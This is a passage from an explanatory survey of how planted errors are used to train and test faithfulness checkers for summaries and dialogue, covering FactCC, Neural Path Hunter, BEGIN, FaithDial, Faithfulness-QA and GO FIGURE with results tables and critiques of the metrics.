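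In *SummaC* (2021), Laban, Schnabel and colleagues found a similar drop when they trained a different language model, RoBERTa, on FactCC's data. It scored 75.9% on FactCC's test sentences but 57.6% on a set of BBC summaries and 59.4% on Pagnoni and colleagues' FRANK benchmark, which mixes the two kinds of news.

### How much the planted errors contributed

The comparison with models trained on MNLI and FEVER favours FactCC. Before training on those datasets, the team removed every example labelled neutral, leaving only entailment and contradiction. The training data therefore had no claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts, although such claims are also unfaithful. The models trained on MNLI also had no whole articles in their training data, because MNLI's sources average 22 words, according to Utama and colleagues, compared with 546 in FactCC's data.

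The team's other experiment avoids the difference in length. It uses data from an earlier study, in which each item has one sentence from an article and two claims about it, one correct and one incorrect. A model gets the item wrong if it rates the incorrect claim as more likely to be consistent. FactCC got 30.0% of the items wrong, compared with 32.4% for the best model in the earlier study and 50% for guessing. In the published version, the team's own MNLI model got 32.1% wrong. FactCC beat that model by about two points here, compared with more than 20 points on whole articles.

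Part of this change may come from the task, since choosing the better of two claims is different from judging one claim alone. But later experiments suggest that length also contributes. Utama and colleagues trained a model on MNLI, this time counting neutral examples as unfaithful, and tested it on FactCC's hand-labelled sentences. It scored 57% when given the whole article at once and 72% when the article was split into sentences. When they instead kept the articles whole and added 100,000 of FactCC's training examples, both consistent and inconsistent, it scored 74%. Splitting the articles therefore helped almost as much as adding the examples, although it takes far more computation.

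However, adding DocNLI, another dataset with long sources, left the score at 58%, so longer sources are not enough by themselves. Models seem to have learned from FactCC's data to find the relevant part of a news article, as well as to detect a wrong name or number.

Laban and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their checker uses an existing NLI model to compare each summary sentence with each article sentence, then turns the resulting scores into one. The simplest version averages the highest score for each summary sentence. It needs no planted errors and reached 83.8% on FactCC's test. A second version reached 89.5% after using 10,000 of FactCC's examples, a hundredth of the original data, to learn how to combine the scores. The planted errors were used to set only about 50 numbers in a checker whose NLI model could already judge entailment.

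### Marking the error

Kryściński and colleagues trained a second version, FactCCX, using the program's record of where each sentence came from and how it was changed. FactCCX marks the relevant passage in the article and any suspect words in the claim. Its balanced accuracy was 72.88%, about the same as FactCC's.

In one test article, publicist Angela Moore said that the musician B.B. King was back home and enjoying time with his grandchildren. A summariser wrote that Moore was back home "enjoying time with his grandchildren", and FactCCX correctly rejected the claim. Nobody planted this error, but it closely resembles an entity swap, so FactCC's training method should work best on errors of this kind.

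The team had no correct highlights to compare with FactCCX's, so they asked crowd workers. Three people judged each of 100 test sentences, half of them faithful, with the model's highlights shown. About 92% of them found the highlights in the article at least somewhat helpful, and 81% said the same of the highlights in the claim. Other workers highlighted the text themselves without seeing the model's highlights. In about 65% of cases, the model's highlight lay entirely within the worker's, for both the article and the claim.

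Highlights also cut the average time workers spent on each sentence from 225 seconds to 178. Agreement between workers rose from a kappa of 0.16 to 0.25, which is still low. Better agreement doesn't necessarily mean better judgments, since the workers all saw the same highlights and could have followed the same wrong one.

### What FactCC missed

The team looked through FactCC's mistakes and found that most involved summaries that violated common sense. People spot these errors easily, but writing a rule that produces them is hard. FactCC also checks each summary sentence separately, so it can miss errors that depend on several sentences, such as events in the wrong order or a pronoun that refers to the wrong person.

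The published version adds that FactCC struggles with heavily reworded claims, particularly if their support is spread across the article. For example, FactCC rejected the correct claim that *The Dukes of Hazzard* ran from 1979 to 1985. The article says in one place that the actor James Best became famous in 1979, when the show began, and in another that it ran until 1985. FactCC also rejected a claim that a lawyer called the charges against his client "baseless", where the article has "completely unsubstantiated". Sometimes the model may not have received the supporting text, because BERT can take in at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and many of the articles are longer.

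One of the errors FactCC accepted was a changed verb. North Korea had accused Mexico of illegally holding one of its cargo ships, but the summary said it accused Mexico of "using" the ship. None of the edits used to create FactCC's training data resembles this, and AdvFact, a later benchmark with planted errors, confirmed that FactCC is weak on changed verbs. FactCC also accepted a summary that said a dead motorcyclist "has been named", although police had given no details about him except that he lived locally.

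These examples are consistent with a broader tendency to treat copying as a sign of faithfulness. Utama and colleagues sorted the hand-labelled sentences by how much of their wording came from the article. On a group with very high overlap, a model trained with FactCC's data accepted most of the unfaithful sentences and scored close to 50%. This is surprising because the planted errors in its training data are near-copies with one piece changed. Utama and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that FactCC does well mainly where copied sentences happen to be right and reworded ones wrong.

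Researchers still use FactCC. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) reports it as one of five faithfulness metrics, alongside newer checkers such as FaithLens. FaithLens has 8 billion parameters, against FactCC's 110 million, and was trained on different data. *FaithLens* (2025) describes using large reasoning models such as DeepSeek-V3.2-Think to write training examples with explanations. A new summariser that gets a higher FactCC score than an old one may be more faithful, or may only copy more from the source.

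## Neural Path Hunter and BEGIN: altered entities and verbs in dialogue

A chatbot that answers from supplied knowledge can be unfaithful in the same ways as a summariser, but the source and the claim differ from those in FactCC. The source may be a single passage or a few database entries. The claim is a turn in a conversation, and parts of it, such as a greeting or a question to the user, state no fact. Two projects from 2021, both with Nouha Dziri of the University of Alberta as first author, planted errors to train checkers for such replies. Neural Path Hunter altered the replies, while BEGIN altered the knowledge and had a model write the reply.

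### Marking wrong names in a reply

Neural Path Hunter uses conversations from OpenDialKG, a dataset in which pairs of crowd workers chatted about films, books, music and sport. One worker in each pair could draw on facts from Freebase, a public database that stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Crescendo, written by, Becca Fitzpatrick). The linked triples form a knowledge graph. A reply's source consists of the triples supplied for it and the part of the graph close to the entities under discussion.

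Dziri and colleagues first trained GPT-2 on these conversations and had three people judge each of 1,500 replies. Between 21% and 40% of the replies contained a hallucination, depending on how GPT-2 chose its next word. Most of the hallucinations brought in something from outside the nearby graph, and far fewer connected the graph's own entities wrongly. Since the errors mostly involved names of people, titles and places, the team built a critic that checks a reply word by word and marks the hallucinated entities.

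They had no labelled replies to train it on, so they took the crowd workers' replies as clean examples and corrupted them in two ways:

- For extrinsic negatives, a program replaces each entity with another of the same type that appears in neither the nearby graph nor the conversation.
- For intrinsic negatives, it swaps the subject and object, so that "Crescendo was written by Becca Fitzpatrick" becomes "Becca Fitzpatrick was written by Crescendo". (A symmetric relation such as marriage would survive this swap.)

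About 60% of the corrupted replies are extrinsic and 40% intrinsic.

The ban on entities from the nearby graph makes it less likely that the source also supports the replacement. For example, the graph lists Roald Dahl as the author of both *The BFG* and *James and the Giant Peach*, so swapping one title for the other would leave a reply faithful.

To test the critic, the team generated 500 new replies with GPT-2 and asked people to mark the hallucinated words. These errors are natural, so the test set wasn't built the same way as the training set. In the table, precision is the share of the critic's marks that were correct, and recall is the share of the hallucinated words it found.

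| Planted errors used in training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 44.9% | 32.5% | 37.7% |
| Entities replaced | 68.7% | 46.9% | 55.8% |
| Both kinds | 83.1% | 61.0% | 70.4% |

The gain of nearly 15 points from the swaps is odd. When GPT-2 always picks its most probable next word, as it did for this test, fewer than 4% of its replies contain an intrinsic error, so catching more of those can't account for the gain. Training on replaced entities alone may teach the critic a shortcut. Every planted name is missing from the source, so the critic can learn to look up names and ignore what the reply says about them. In a swapped reply, both names are in the source, so the critic also has to check how the reply relates them. Dziri and colleagues conclude instead that the critic can detect both kinds of hallucination, but they don't report separate scores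 for each kind.

Even the best version of the critic missed 39% of the hallucinated material. The clean training examples may be part of the reason. The team found that 54.8% of the replies in OpenDialKG mention an entity that neither the conversation nor the immediately surrounding graph supports, because crowd workers drew on their own knowledge of films and books. The critic is trained to treat these mentions as faithful, so it learns to accept some unsupported names. It later flagged only 5.2% of the human-written replies in the test data. The two percentages may not cover the same replies, since the team dropped turns with no attached facts, but the gap is still large enough to matter.

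### Correcting the replies

The critic is one half of Neural Path Hunter. The other half tries to repair what the critic marks:

1. It blanks out each marked entity.
2. A language model reads the conversation, the supplied facts and the reply with its gaps, and computes a vector for each gap.
3. A second model, based on GPT-2, turns that vector into a query and scores the entities in the nearby graph against it.
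4. The highest-scoring entity fills the gap.

Given human-written replies with entities blanked out, the method ranked the correct entity first 73% of the time and in the top three 92% of the time.

The team applied Neural Path Hunter to three dialogue systems and measured the results in three ways. They computed FEQA, a question-answering metric that Durmus and colleagues had designed for summaries, using the conversation and the graph's triples in place of the article. They also measured the share of replies that the critic flagged. Finally, people judged 200 replies per system, all of which the critic had flagged before correction.

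| System | FEQA score | Replies flagged by the critic | Flagged replies that people judged hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-KG | 26.5 → 29.0 | 19.0% → 11.7% | 97.5% → 56.5% |
| AdapterBot | 23.1 → 27.2 | 26.7% → 18.5% | 95.5% → 59.0% |
| GPT2-KE | 19.5 → 26.2 | 28.9% → 20.3% | 97.0% → 58.5% |

The critic graded corrections to replies it had flagged itself, which looks circular. If it missed hallucinations, the repairs would look better than they are. After correction, it still flagged 62% to 70% of those replies. Human judges still found hallucinations in 57% to 59% of their sample, so the critic was, if anything, slightly stricter.

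A second problem is that the critic and the human judges assessed each corrected reply against its source plus the triple that supplied the new entity, but assessed the original reply against the source alone. Counting the triple as support is defensible because it is a real fact from the graph, but the scores before and after correction are measured against different sources.

The human evaluation also doesn't measure the errors that the critic missed, because it included only flagged replies. Asked about the film *The Heart Is Deceitful Above All Things*, one system answered that Tony Kaye wrote it and Scarlett Johansson starred in it. The critic flagged only Johansson. The repaired reply names an actor who is in the film but still wrongly credits Kaye as its writer.

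The critic's selectivity is still valuable. When the team skipped the critic and replaced every entity in GPT2-KG's replies, the FEQA score fell from 26.5 for the uncorrected replies to 18.2.

As the last column shows, more than half of the flagged replies were still wrong after repair, often because the nearby graph didn't contain the right answer. One system recommended "The Sea of Monsters by John Green" to somebody who had enjoyed *Thirteen Reasons Why*. The graph around the conversation held only facts about *Thirteen Reasons Why*, so the repair replaced Green with that book's author, Jay Asher, though neither man wrote *The Sea of Monsters*. In another case, the repair changed a reply about the footballer Wayne Rooney's marriage to "he is married to United Kingdom", because the retrieval step doesn't check that the new entity is of a suitable type.

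### Plausible and implausible replacements

Neural Path Hunter's extrinsic edit requires the new entity to have the same type as the old one, which still leaves a wide choice. *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems* (Das, Saha and Srihari, 2023) divides the two original edits into eight, partly by how similar the new entity is to the old one. In a reply about the director Christopher Nolan, Steven Spielberg is a similar replacement and Joe Biden a dissimilar one, though all three are people. Another variant uses an entity of a related type, such as replacing Nolan with Warner Bros. The paper's program measures similarity by comparing the facts recorded in the graph about each entity.

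They also asked people to sort the hallucinations in 800 GPT-2 replies. With each of four word-selection methods, the most common hallucination was an entity from outside the graph that resembled the right one. It occurred in 9% to 16% of replies, while dissimilar entities of the same type occurred in 3% to 10%.

Das and colleagues then trained and tested separate checkers on each kind of planted error. The best F1 for marking the wrong words was 64% when the replacement was a similar entity, 72% when it was a dissimilar one and 81% when it was an entity of a related type. Swaps between similar entities, the error GPT-2 made most often, were the hardest to detect when planted. A test that picks replacements at random within a type will contain many dissimilar entities and few similar ones, so it will make a checker look better than it is.

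They also retested a critic trained with Neural Path Hunter's edits on 500 human-verified examples. It scored 68% for marking words, compared with 86% for their own best checker. The comparison favors their checkers, because 300 of the examples came from their own planted errors and only 200 from real GPT-2 replies. The critic had scored a similar 70% on natural errors alone.

### Editing the source instead of the reply

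None of these edits changes a verb, so a critic trained on them gets no examples of replies with the right names but the wrong event, such as a claim that Becca Fitzpatrick illustrated *Crescendo*. A fluent chatbot is also unlikely to produce anything like the swapped replies.

BEGIN, the dialogue benchmark behind *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, comes with a training set of about 8,000 examples that takes a different approach. Here the source is a passage of text. Dziri and colleagues alter the passage in one of three ways:

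- They swap its subject and object.
- They replace up to two verbs with other verbs in the same tense.
- They replace up to two entities with others of the same type.

GPT-2 then generates a reply from the conversation and the altered passage. The training example pairs this reply with the original passage and labels the reply unsupported.

The passage could again be the warehouse sentence, "Marta Ruiz sold the Lisbon warehouse to Halden Ltd in March 2021". A program changes Lisbon to Porto, and the user asks what Halden has been buying. From the altered passage, GPT-2 might answer, "I think they bought a warehouse in Porto a couple of years ago!" The original passage doesn't support that reply, which GPT-2 wrote itself after the program edited only the passage.

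This removes several traces that direct edits leave. If the program changes "sold" to "leased" in the passage, GPT-2 can use the preposition and word order that the new verb requires, and its reply can read smoothly even if the edited passage doesn't. The reply also has the length, tone and chattiness of the model's ordinary output, so a checker can't separate faithful from unfaithful examples by detecting which ones a program has edited. The error can also appear in a reworded sentence, whereas FactCC's planted errors mostly appear in near-copies of the source.

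The drawback is that the label now depends on what GPT-2 does with the passage. Suppose it answers the question about Halden with "They bought a warehouse in March 2021". This reply uses only the unaltered parts, so the original passage supports it and the label is wrong. Swapped passages carry a similar risk. If a passage says that a warehouse sold Marta Ruiz, a language model may restore the sensible order and produce a reply that the original passage supports.

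GPT-2 may also generate a reply that has no basis in the passage. In *FaithDial*, a later study of the same kind of conversation, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-2 on the dataset Wizard of Wikipedia and used a critic to check its replies. The critic classified 60% of them as unfaithful, even though nobody had altered the sources. Such replies do less harm because the original passage doesn't support them either, so their label is right, although the error isn't the one the program was designed to plant.

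Editing the source therefore gives up some of the control that makes planted errors attractive. The record of the edit shows what changed in the passage, but not which words of the reply are wrong or whether the edit caused those errors. Such examples can train a checker that judges whole replies, but they can't directly train one like Neural Path Hunter's critic, which needs a label for each word. They also don't form minimal pairs, because GPT-2's replies to the original and altered passages can differ throughout.

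The training set's other unsupported examples use negation, replace adjectives with their antonyms, or are off topic. Off-topic examples are useful, even though they are easy to reject, because chatbots do drift off topic and a checker trained only on subtle errors might not recognise an obvious one.

### The test on 12,288 replies

BEGIN's test material is 12,288 replies written by four dialogue systems. The conversations come from three datasets whose sources include Wikipedia text and articles about films. People labelled each reply as fully attributable to the passage, not fully attributable, or generic, meaning too vague to need support ("That's nice").

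Dziri and colleagues trained the language model T5 on four datasets in turn and tested each version on these replies. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

| Training data for T5 | What the training examples are | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue NLI (DNLI) | Pairs of sentences from dialogue | 25.6% |
| MNLI | Pairs of sentences from many kinds of text | 34.6% |
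| AugWoW | Replies written from irrelevant evidence or none | 37.8% |
| BEGIN's training set | Mainly replies written from altered passages | 45.9% |

AugWoW is the most informative comparison because it also creates unsupported replies by manipulating the evidence. It supplies the wrong evidence or withholds it, whereas BEGIN's edits leave most of the passage intact. BEGIN's eight-point lead suggests that training on near misses helps more than training on complete mismatches, though the two datasets also differ in other ways.

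The version trained on planted errors leads the MNLI version by 11 points in macro F1, but this lead should be read with care because the MNLI version has slightly higher average precision and average recall. The measures can disagree because a large gap between precision and recall on a label lowers that label's F1. Suppose a checker has 90% precision and 10% recall on one label, and 30% precision and 90% recall on another. Its average precision is 60% and its average recall is 50%, but its F1 scores are 18% and 45%, which gives a macro F1 of 31.5%. A checker with 50% precision and recall on both labels has a macro F1 of 50%, although its average precision is lower and its average recall is the same.

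The planted errors thus made T5's performance more even across the three labels, but didn't make it more accurate on every measure. Part of the unevenness may come from a mismatch between the MNLI and BEGIN labels. NLI treats both "That's nice" and an invented fact as neutral, so training on MNLI does little to teach a model to tell them apart, as BEGIN requires.

Training a checker on planted errors doesn't always work better on these replies than training it on MNLI. A RoBERTa-large checker trained on Das and colleagues' entity edits scored 55.1% on BEGIN, compared with 61.1% for the same model trained on MNLI. These figures come from a simpler test than the three-label one, and the size of the gap is uncertain because the MNLI figure appears to be an accuracy and theirs an F1. They attribute the result to BEGIN's hallucinations being different from the wrong entities their checker was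 trained on. For example, some replies add more information than the source gives.

Rules for altering the source may also be too predictable. Zhang, Gangal and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses*. They had GPT-4 rewrite chatbots' replies without giving it a list of error types. T5 scored 47.3% on BEGIN's test data when trained on these replies and 45.9% when trained on edited passages, so predictability seems to have made little difference on this benchmark. GPT-4 of the same period, without such training, scored 32.3%.

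Their other results support the objection more strongly. Zhang and colleagues classified the hallucinations in GPT-4's replies to conversations from OpenDialKG, the dataset that Neural Path Hunter used. New entities accounted for 5% of these hallucinations, compared with 68% of Das and colleagues' planted errors. In 54% of cases, GPT-4 instead attached an unsupported attribute to an entity that belonged in the reply. GPT-2's typical mistake of 2021 had become rare in a stronger model three years later, so edits designed around it no longer resembled most of the errors that a checker needed to catch.

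BEGIN's edits have also helped to train chatbots. For FaithDial, Dziri and colleagues altered verbs and entities in the source passages, had a model write up to eight bad replies from the altered passages, and trained T5 to distinguish them from the correct reply. People found hallucinations in 19.9% of the resulting chatbot's replies and in 23.2% of those from a T5 trained on the same conversations without the bad replies. The improvement can't be attributed to the planted errors alone, because the bad replies also included hallucinations written by crowd workers.

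### Copied words as a misleading cue

Among the 12,288 labelled replies, Dziri and colleagues separated those that copy the passage's wording from those that rephrase it, and compared the scores that metrics gave each group. A sound metric should score supported replies above unsupported ones regardless of wording, but the metrics scored unsupported replies that copied the passage's words higher than supported replies that paraphrased it.

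In the warehouse passage, for example, the unsupported sentence "Marta Ruiz sold the Porto warehouse to Halden Ltd in March 2021" shares 11 of its 12 words with the source, while the supported sentence "The Lisbon building changed hands in 2021" shares only four of its seven. A metric that counts shared words will score the unsupported one higher. Metrics based on trained models won't necessarily do so, but shared words can influence them too. Durmus and colleagues had already suggested in 2020 that entailment models might rely on shared words, because the models had trouble telling faithful from unfaithful summary sentences when both overlapped heavily with the article.

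The problem also occurs in summarisation. FactCC tends to accept near-copies, and *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) found the same bias when comparing summarisation systems. Systems that copied more of the article's words tended to score higher on each of the faithfulness metrics examined. Copying does make some mistakes less likely, so the higher scores may be partly deserved.

FaithDial's chatbots include T5-CTRL, whose training encourages it to reuse the passage's words, and a T5 trained to reject bad replies, which reuses fewer. T5-CTRL's replies scored higher on BERTScore for closeness to the source (0.46 against 0.39). But people found hallucinations in 20.8% of T5-CTRL's replies and 19.9% of the other system's, so the lower-scoring system was at least as faithful. They also rated the lower-scoring system higher for putting the source's information in its own words (2.92 against 1.42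 on a four-point scale).

A training set can weaken the cue by including faithful examples worded differently from the source. FactCC's back-translation was one attempt at this. For FaithDial, Dziri and colleagues had crowd workers rewrite more than 21,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia to make them faithful, and told them not to copy stretches of the passage. A critic trained on 20,000 faithful replies, most of them rewritten in this way, and 14,000 hallucinated originals reached 71.6% accuracy on BEGIN, compared with 61.1% after training on MNLI. Crowd workers had made the errors in the originals while chatting, often by inventing personal experiences, so these were natural errors rather than planted ones. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the paraphrases from that of natural errors and human labels.

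Dziri and colleagues also found that the metrics did substantially worse on BEGIN's longer sources. NLI models had similarly struggled with whole news articles in the experiments on FactCC's data.

### Testing whether a model follows its source

BEGIN's method works only if the model that writes the reply uses the altered passage. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, April 2026), a dataset, uses the same kind of edit to study whether models do this. It starts from SQuAD and TriviaQA, two collections of questions, each paired with a passage containing the answer. A program finds the named entity that answers the question and replaces it throughout the passage with another of the same type, taken from a bank of 76,953 entities.

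In one item, the question is which city the actor David Soul comes from, and the passage has been edited to replace Chicago with Amritsar. A model that answers "Amritsar" has followed the passage, while one that answers "Chicago" has presumably relied on its training. With the original passage, the answer would be "Chicago" either way, so it wouldn't show which source the model used. The dataset has 99,094 such items, from about 175,000 questions. Most of the other questions were excluded because their answers weren't named entities that the program could match.

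Some items share the weaknesses of rule-based edits to claims. The altered passage places Soul's birth in "Amritsar, Illinois" and mentions the Amritsar White Sox. A model that answers "Chicago" may have noticed that the passage is corrupt rather than ignored it. The program also doesn't update pronouns or abbreviations, so it can replace a woman's name with a man's and leave "she" in the rest of the passage.

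Ju and colleagues report that all 200 items in a random sample passed their quality checks. The sample came entirely from SQuAD, and the checks only compare strings, for example to confirm that the new entity is present and the old one is gone. One TriviaQA example printed in the paper would apparently fail. The question is which island group uses the rufiyaa, and the "faithful" answer is Sri Lanka, but the quoted passage still says Maldives. This may be a misprint, but if the dataset contains the item as printed, a model that reads the passage correctly will be marked wrong. An AI agent carried out the project under human supervision, from the idea to the draft of the paper. It didn't test any models on the dataset, so we don't yet know how often they follow the altered passages.

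The edit in *Faithfulness-QA* resembles BEGIN's, but it tests a question-answering model rather than a checker. A checker receives both the source and the claim, and passes if it correctly judges whether the source supports the claim. In *Faithfulness-QA*, the model receives a source and a question, writes the claim itself, and passes if it repeats the planted entity. "Amritsar" is the faithful answer here because the altered passage is the source, though it would be a hallucination if the source were the original passage.

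A model might follow passages when answering and still fail to detect when somebody else's answer departs from one. Pairing each altered passage with both answers could turn the items into a test for checkers, which should accept "Amritsar" and reject "Chicago". This would be harder than the usual test because the claim to reject is true in the world, so a checker that relies on its own memory would accept it.

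## GO FIGURE: whether a metric's score falls as errors are added

FactCC, Neural Path Hunter and BEGIN used planted errors to train checkers. *GO FIGURE*, by Saadia Gabriel of the University of Washington and colleagues, used them only to test existing metrics. It plants one error in a human-written summary, then more, and checks whether the metric's average score keeps falling.

### Five conditions and two bounds

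Gabriel and colleagues write a metric as M(D, S), the score it gives to a summary S of a document D. They argue that a metric of faithfulness should meet five conditions:

- It has bounds, M(D, Sᵣ) ≤ M(D, S) ≤ M(D, S_f), where S_f is the reference summary of the document and Sᵣ is an unrelated summary drawn at random from the same collection.
- It is sensitive, so its score falls as the number of errors rises.
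- It is robust, so this happens with every common type of error.
- It is general, so this happens with different kinds of text.
- It agrees with human judgments of faithfulness.

The bounds show whether a fall in score is large or small. A two-point fall is small if the reference scores 80 points above an unrelated summary, but large if it scores only four points above.

The upper bound doesn't have to be perfectly faithful, which matters because most reference summaries in XSum, the BBC collection, add material that isn't in the article. Gabriel and colleagues assume only that the original summary is at least as faithful as a copy with planted errors, and this assumption is nearly always safe.

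GO FIGURE took 500 document-summary pairs from each of three collections: XSum, the longer CNN/Daily Mail summaries, and SAMSum, a set of written conversations with summaries. A program planted up to one, two or three errors in each reference summary. For entity errors, it swapped names or pronouns. For non-entity errors, it negated a verb or replaced an adjective with its antonym, so that drugs described as "powerful" became "weak". The team repeated the random edits five times and averaged the scores.

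Many short summaries have nothing suitable to change, so the sets contain fewer errors on average than their "up to" limits allow. On XSum, the set with up to one entity error averaged 0.59 errors per summary, and 41% of its summaries were unchanged. The set with up to three averaged 1.61. For non-entity errors, the corresponding averages were 0.48 and 1.28.

### Results on BBC summaries

The study tested ten metrics, all of which compare the summary with the document, and the table below shows six of them. SummaQA reverses FEQA's method by writing questions about the document and answering them from the summary. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for entity errors and the second for non-entity errors.

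| Metric | Reference | Up to 1 error | Up to 2 errors | Up to 3 errors | Unrelated summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEQA | 27.87 | 23.20 / 26.94 | 20.05 / 26.55 | 15.81 / 26.06 | 1.18 |
| SummaQA (F1) | 4.48 | 3.80 / 4.31 | 3.40 / 4.22 | 3.13 / 4.14 | 0.26 |
| BERTScore | 83.76 | 83.53 / 83.56 | 83.36 / 83.38 | 83.21 / 83.26 | 80.08 |
| ROUGE-2 | 2.56 | 2.54 / 2.56 | 2.51 / 2.54 | 2.49 / 2.52 | 0.39 |
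| ROUGE-1 | 10.61 | 10.49 / 10.76 | 10.40 / 10.86 | 10.33 / 10.92 | 5.44 |
| ROUGE-L | 9.32 | 9.22 / 9.42 | 9.16 / 9.49 | 9.10 / 9.55 | 4.94 |

FEQA is much more sensitive to entity errors than to non-entity errors. Its score falls by 12 points, or 45% of the distance between its bounds, with up to three entity errors, but by less than two points, or 7%, with up to three non-entity errors. There were fewer non-entity errors, but this explains little of the difference, because the score falls by about 7.5 points per entity error and 1.4 per non-entity error.

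The likely reason is how FEQA chooses its questions. As Durmus and colleagues describe it, the program hides a noun phrase or a name in the summary and writes a question whose answer is the hidden words. The verb appears only in the question. If a summary says that Charlotte Thomson did not buy an old toilet block, one question might be "Who did not buy the old toilet block?" A question-answering model that ignores the "not" will find "Charlotte Thomson" in the article, and FEQA will count a match.

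BERTScore changes little, but its bounds are less than four points apart. It falls by 15% of that distance for entity errors and 14% for the others, so its sensitivity varies far less by error type than FEQA's.

ROUGE-1 rises from 10.76 to 10.92 as non-entity errors increase, when it should fall, and even the lower score is above the reference's 10.61. Gabriel and colleagues illustrate the weakness of word overlap with a ROUGE-L example, a summary saying that Scotland's renewable energy output "increased by 45%". Changing the verb to "decreased" reverses the meaning but does not change the score when the article uses neither word, for instance because it says that output "rose".

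That example explains why the score might not fall, but a rise is probably due to the negation rule. In its F1 form, ROUGE-1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. Suppose an article has 200 words, the summary has 20, and they share 12, including "bought". The score is 24/220, or 10.9%. The program then replaces "bought" with "did not buy". The summary loses one shared word but gains two if "did" and "not" occur anywhere in the article, as such common words often do. The score becomes 26/222, or 11.7%. ROUGE-2 is less prone to this problem because the insertion also breaks up word pairs that used to match.

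As non-entity errors were added, ROUGE-1 stayed almost level on CNN/Daily Mail (14.37 to 14.38) but fell on the SAMSum conversations (26.18 to 25.58). Testing only on conversations would have missed the metric's failure on news, which supports the generality condition.

### A correlation over three points

Gabriel and colleagues measured sensitivity by calculating Pearson's correlation r between the error level (1, 2 or 3) and the average score at that level. Each correlation therefore uses only three points, and r is close to −1 for almost any score that falls from each level to the next. Three averages in random order would fall that way one time in six.

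The p-values reflect this. BLANC-Help, a metric that asks whether a summary helps a language model fill in blanks in the document, averaged 5.73, 5.46 and 5.30 on XSum as entity errors increased. Its correlation is −0.99, which looks nearly perfect, yet the p-value is 0.09. For three points, the standard two-sided test reduces to

p = (2/π) · arccos |r|

so r has to be beyond ±0.997 before p drops below 0.05.

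A low p-value here means mainly that the three points lie on a straight line. With entity errors, ROUGE-L falls from 9.22 to 9.16 to 9.10, a perfectly straight line with p below 0.01. FEQA falls more than sixty times as far, but its p-value is 0.05. ROUGE-L rises with non-entity errors, and that rise is also statistically significant (p = 0.02). The test also understates the strength of the evidence, because it counts each average as one observation although each is calculated from 2,500 edited summaries.

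Such correlations become more stable with more points, but they can still be uncertain. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) examines how metrics' average scores for whole summarisation systems correlate with human scores. For ROUGE-2 on the SummEval benchmark, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from −0.09 to 0.84.

Averages also hide how a metric scores individual summaries. A metric could lower its score for 55% of the edited summaries and raise it for the other 45%, and the mean would still fall smoothly. Such a metric would be little help in deciding whether one particular summary is faithful. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) shows the same gap between overall trends and individual judgments in detectors that read a language model's internal states. Every detector did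 better as the planted hallucinations became more severe, but on counting problems the best one reached an AUROC of only 0.65 even at the highest severity, meaning that it ranked a hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a correct one 65% of the time.

*GO FIGURE*'s test can show whether a metric's average score rises or falls as errors are added. A rise is strong evidence against the metric. A fall rules out one kind of failure, and its size relative to the bounds is more informative than r. The same data would also allow a stricter test that counts how often an edited summary scores below its unedited version, as BUMP later did with pairs written by people.

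### Later checkers under the same test

*Just ClozE!* (2022) repeated the test with newer metrics, including some trained on planted errors. It concludes that all the metrics respond to errors and that the p-values are small enough to be credible, although FactCC's p-values on XSum are 0.25 and 0.17.

The bounds were more informative. On XSum, FactCC scores the reference at 22.40 and an unrelated summary at 23.68. But planted errors lower its score, to 11.34 with up to three entity errors and 5.67 with non-entity errors. Both results make sense given its training data, which included similar negations but no claims about unrelated subjects.

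SummaC, the NLI-based checker of Laban and colleagues, also breaks the lower bound. It scores an unrelated summary at −43.16, higher than a reference with up to one non-entity error at −43.58. This is harder to call a fault, because SummaC's negative scores suggest that it penalises contradictions, and a negated summary contradicts the article while an unrelated one mostly doesn't. Both are unfaithful, so an unrelated summary is a doubtful lower bound for checkers that penalise contradiction.

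Not every question-answering metric is as insensitive to verb errors as FEQA. On CNN/Daily Mail, QAFactEval's score falls from 46.63 to 27.34 with up to three entity errors and to 25.79 with non-entity errors. FEQA's score falls from 37.56 to 25.12 with the entity errors, but only to 35.63 with the non-entity errors.

### The check against human labels

For the fifth condition, Gabriel and colleagues generated summaries with T5 and had the errors labelled by type in 500 of them, 250 from XSum and 250 from SAMSum. They correlated each metric's scores with the number of errors, so a good metric should have a negative correlation.

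| Metric | XSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | −0.17 | 0.03 |
| SummaQA (F1) | −0.12 | −0.14 |
| ROUGE-3 | −0.12 | −0.09 |
| ROUGE-2 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| FEQA | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Most of these correlations are close to zero. Of the twenty for all ten metrics, only BERTScore's on XSum and SummaQA's on SAMSum are statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. FEQA, whose score fell the most on planted entity errors, has a correlation of 0.04 on XSum, slightly in the wrong direction.

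FEQA's correlation is −1.00 on planted errors and 0.04 on natural ones, but the first is calculated over three averages and the second over 250 individual summaries, so the difference doesn't show that planted errors are misleading. Individual scores vary for reasons unrelated to errors, because some articles are easier to ask questions about than others. Suppose FEQA's scores within each planted level had a standard deviation of 30 points, an invented but plausible figure for a score between 0 and 100. The correlation on the planted entity errors, calculated over individual summaries, would then be about −0.10, which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero with a sample of 250.

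The labels also add noise. On 30 XSum summaries, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.32 among three annotators and 0.44 between two, and a single expert labelled the rest. The annotators also looked up less obvious cases in outside knowledge bases, so they could have accepted true details that were missing from the article, which FEQA would mark down.

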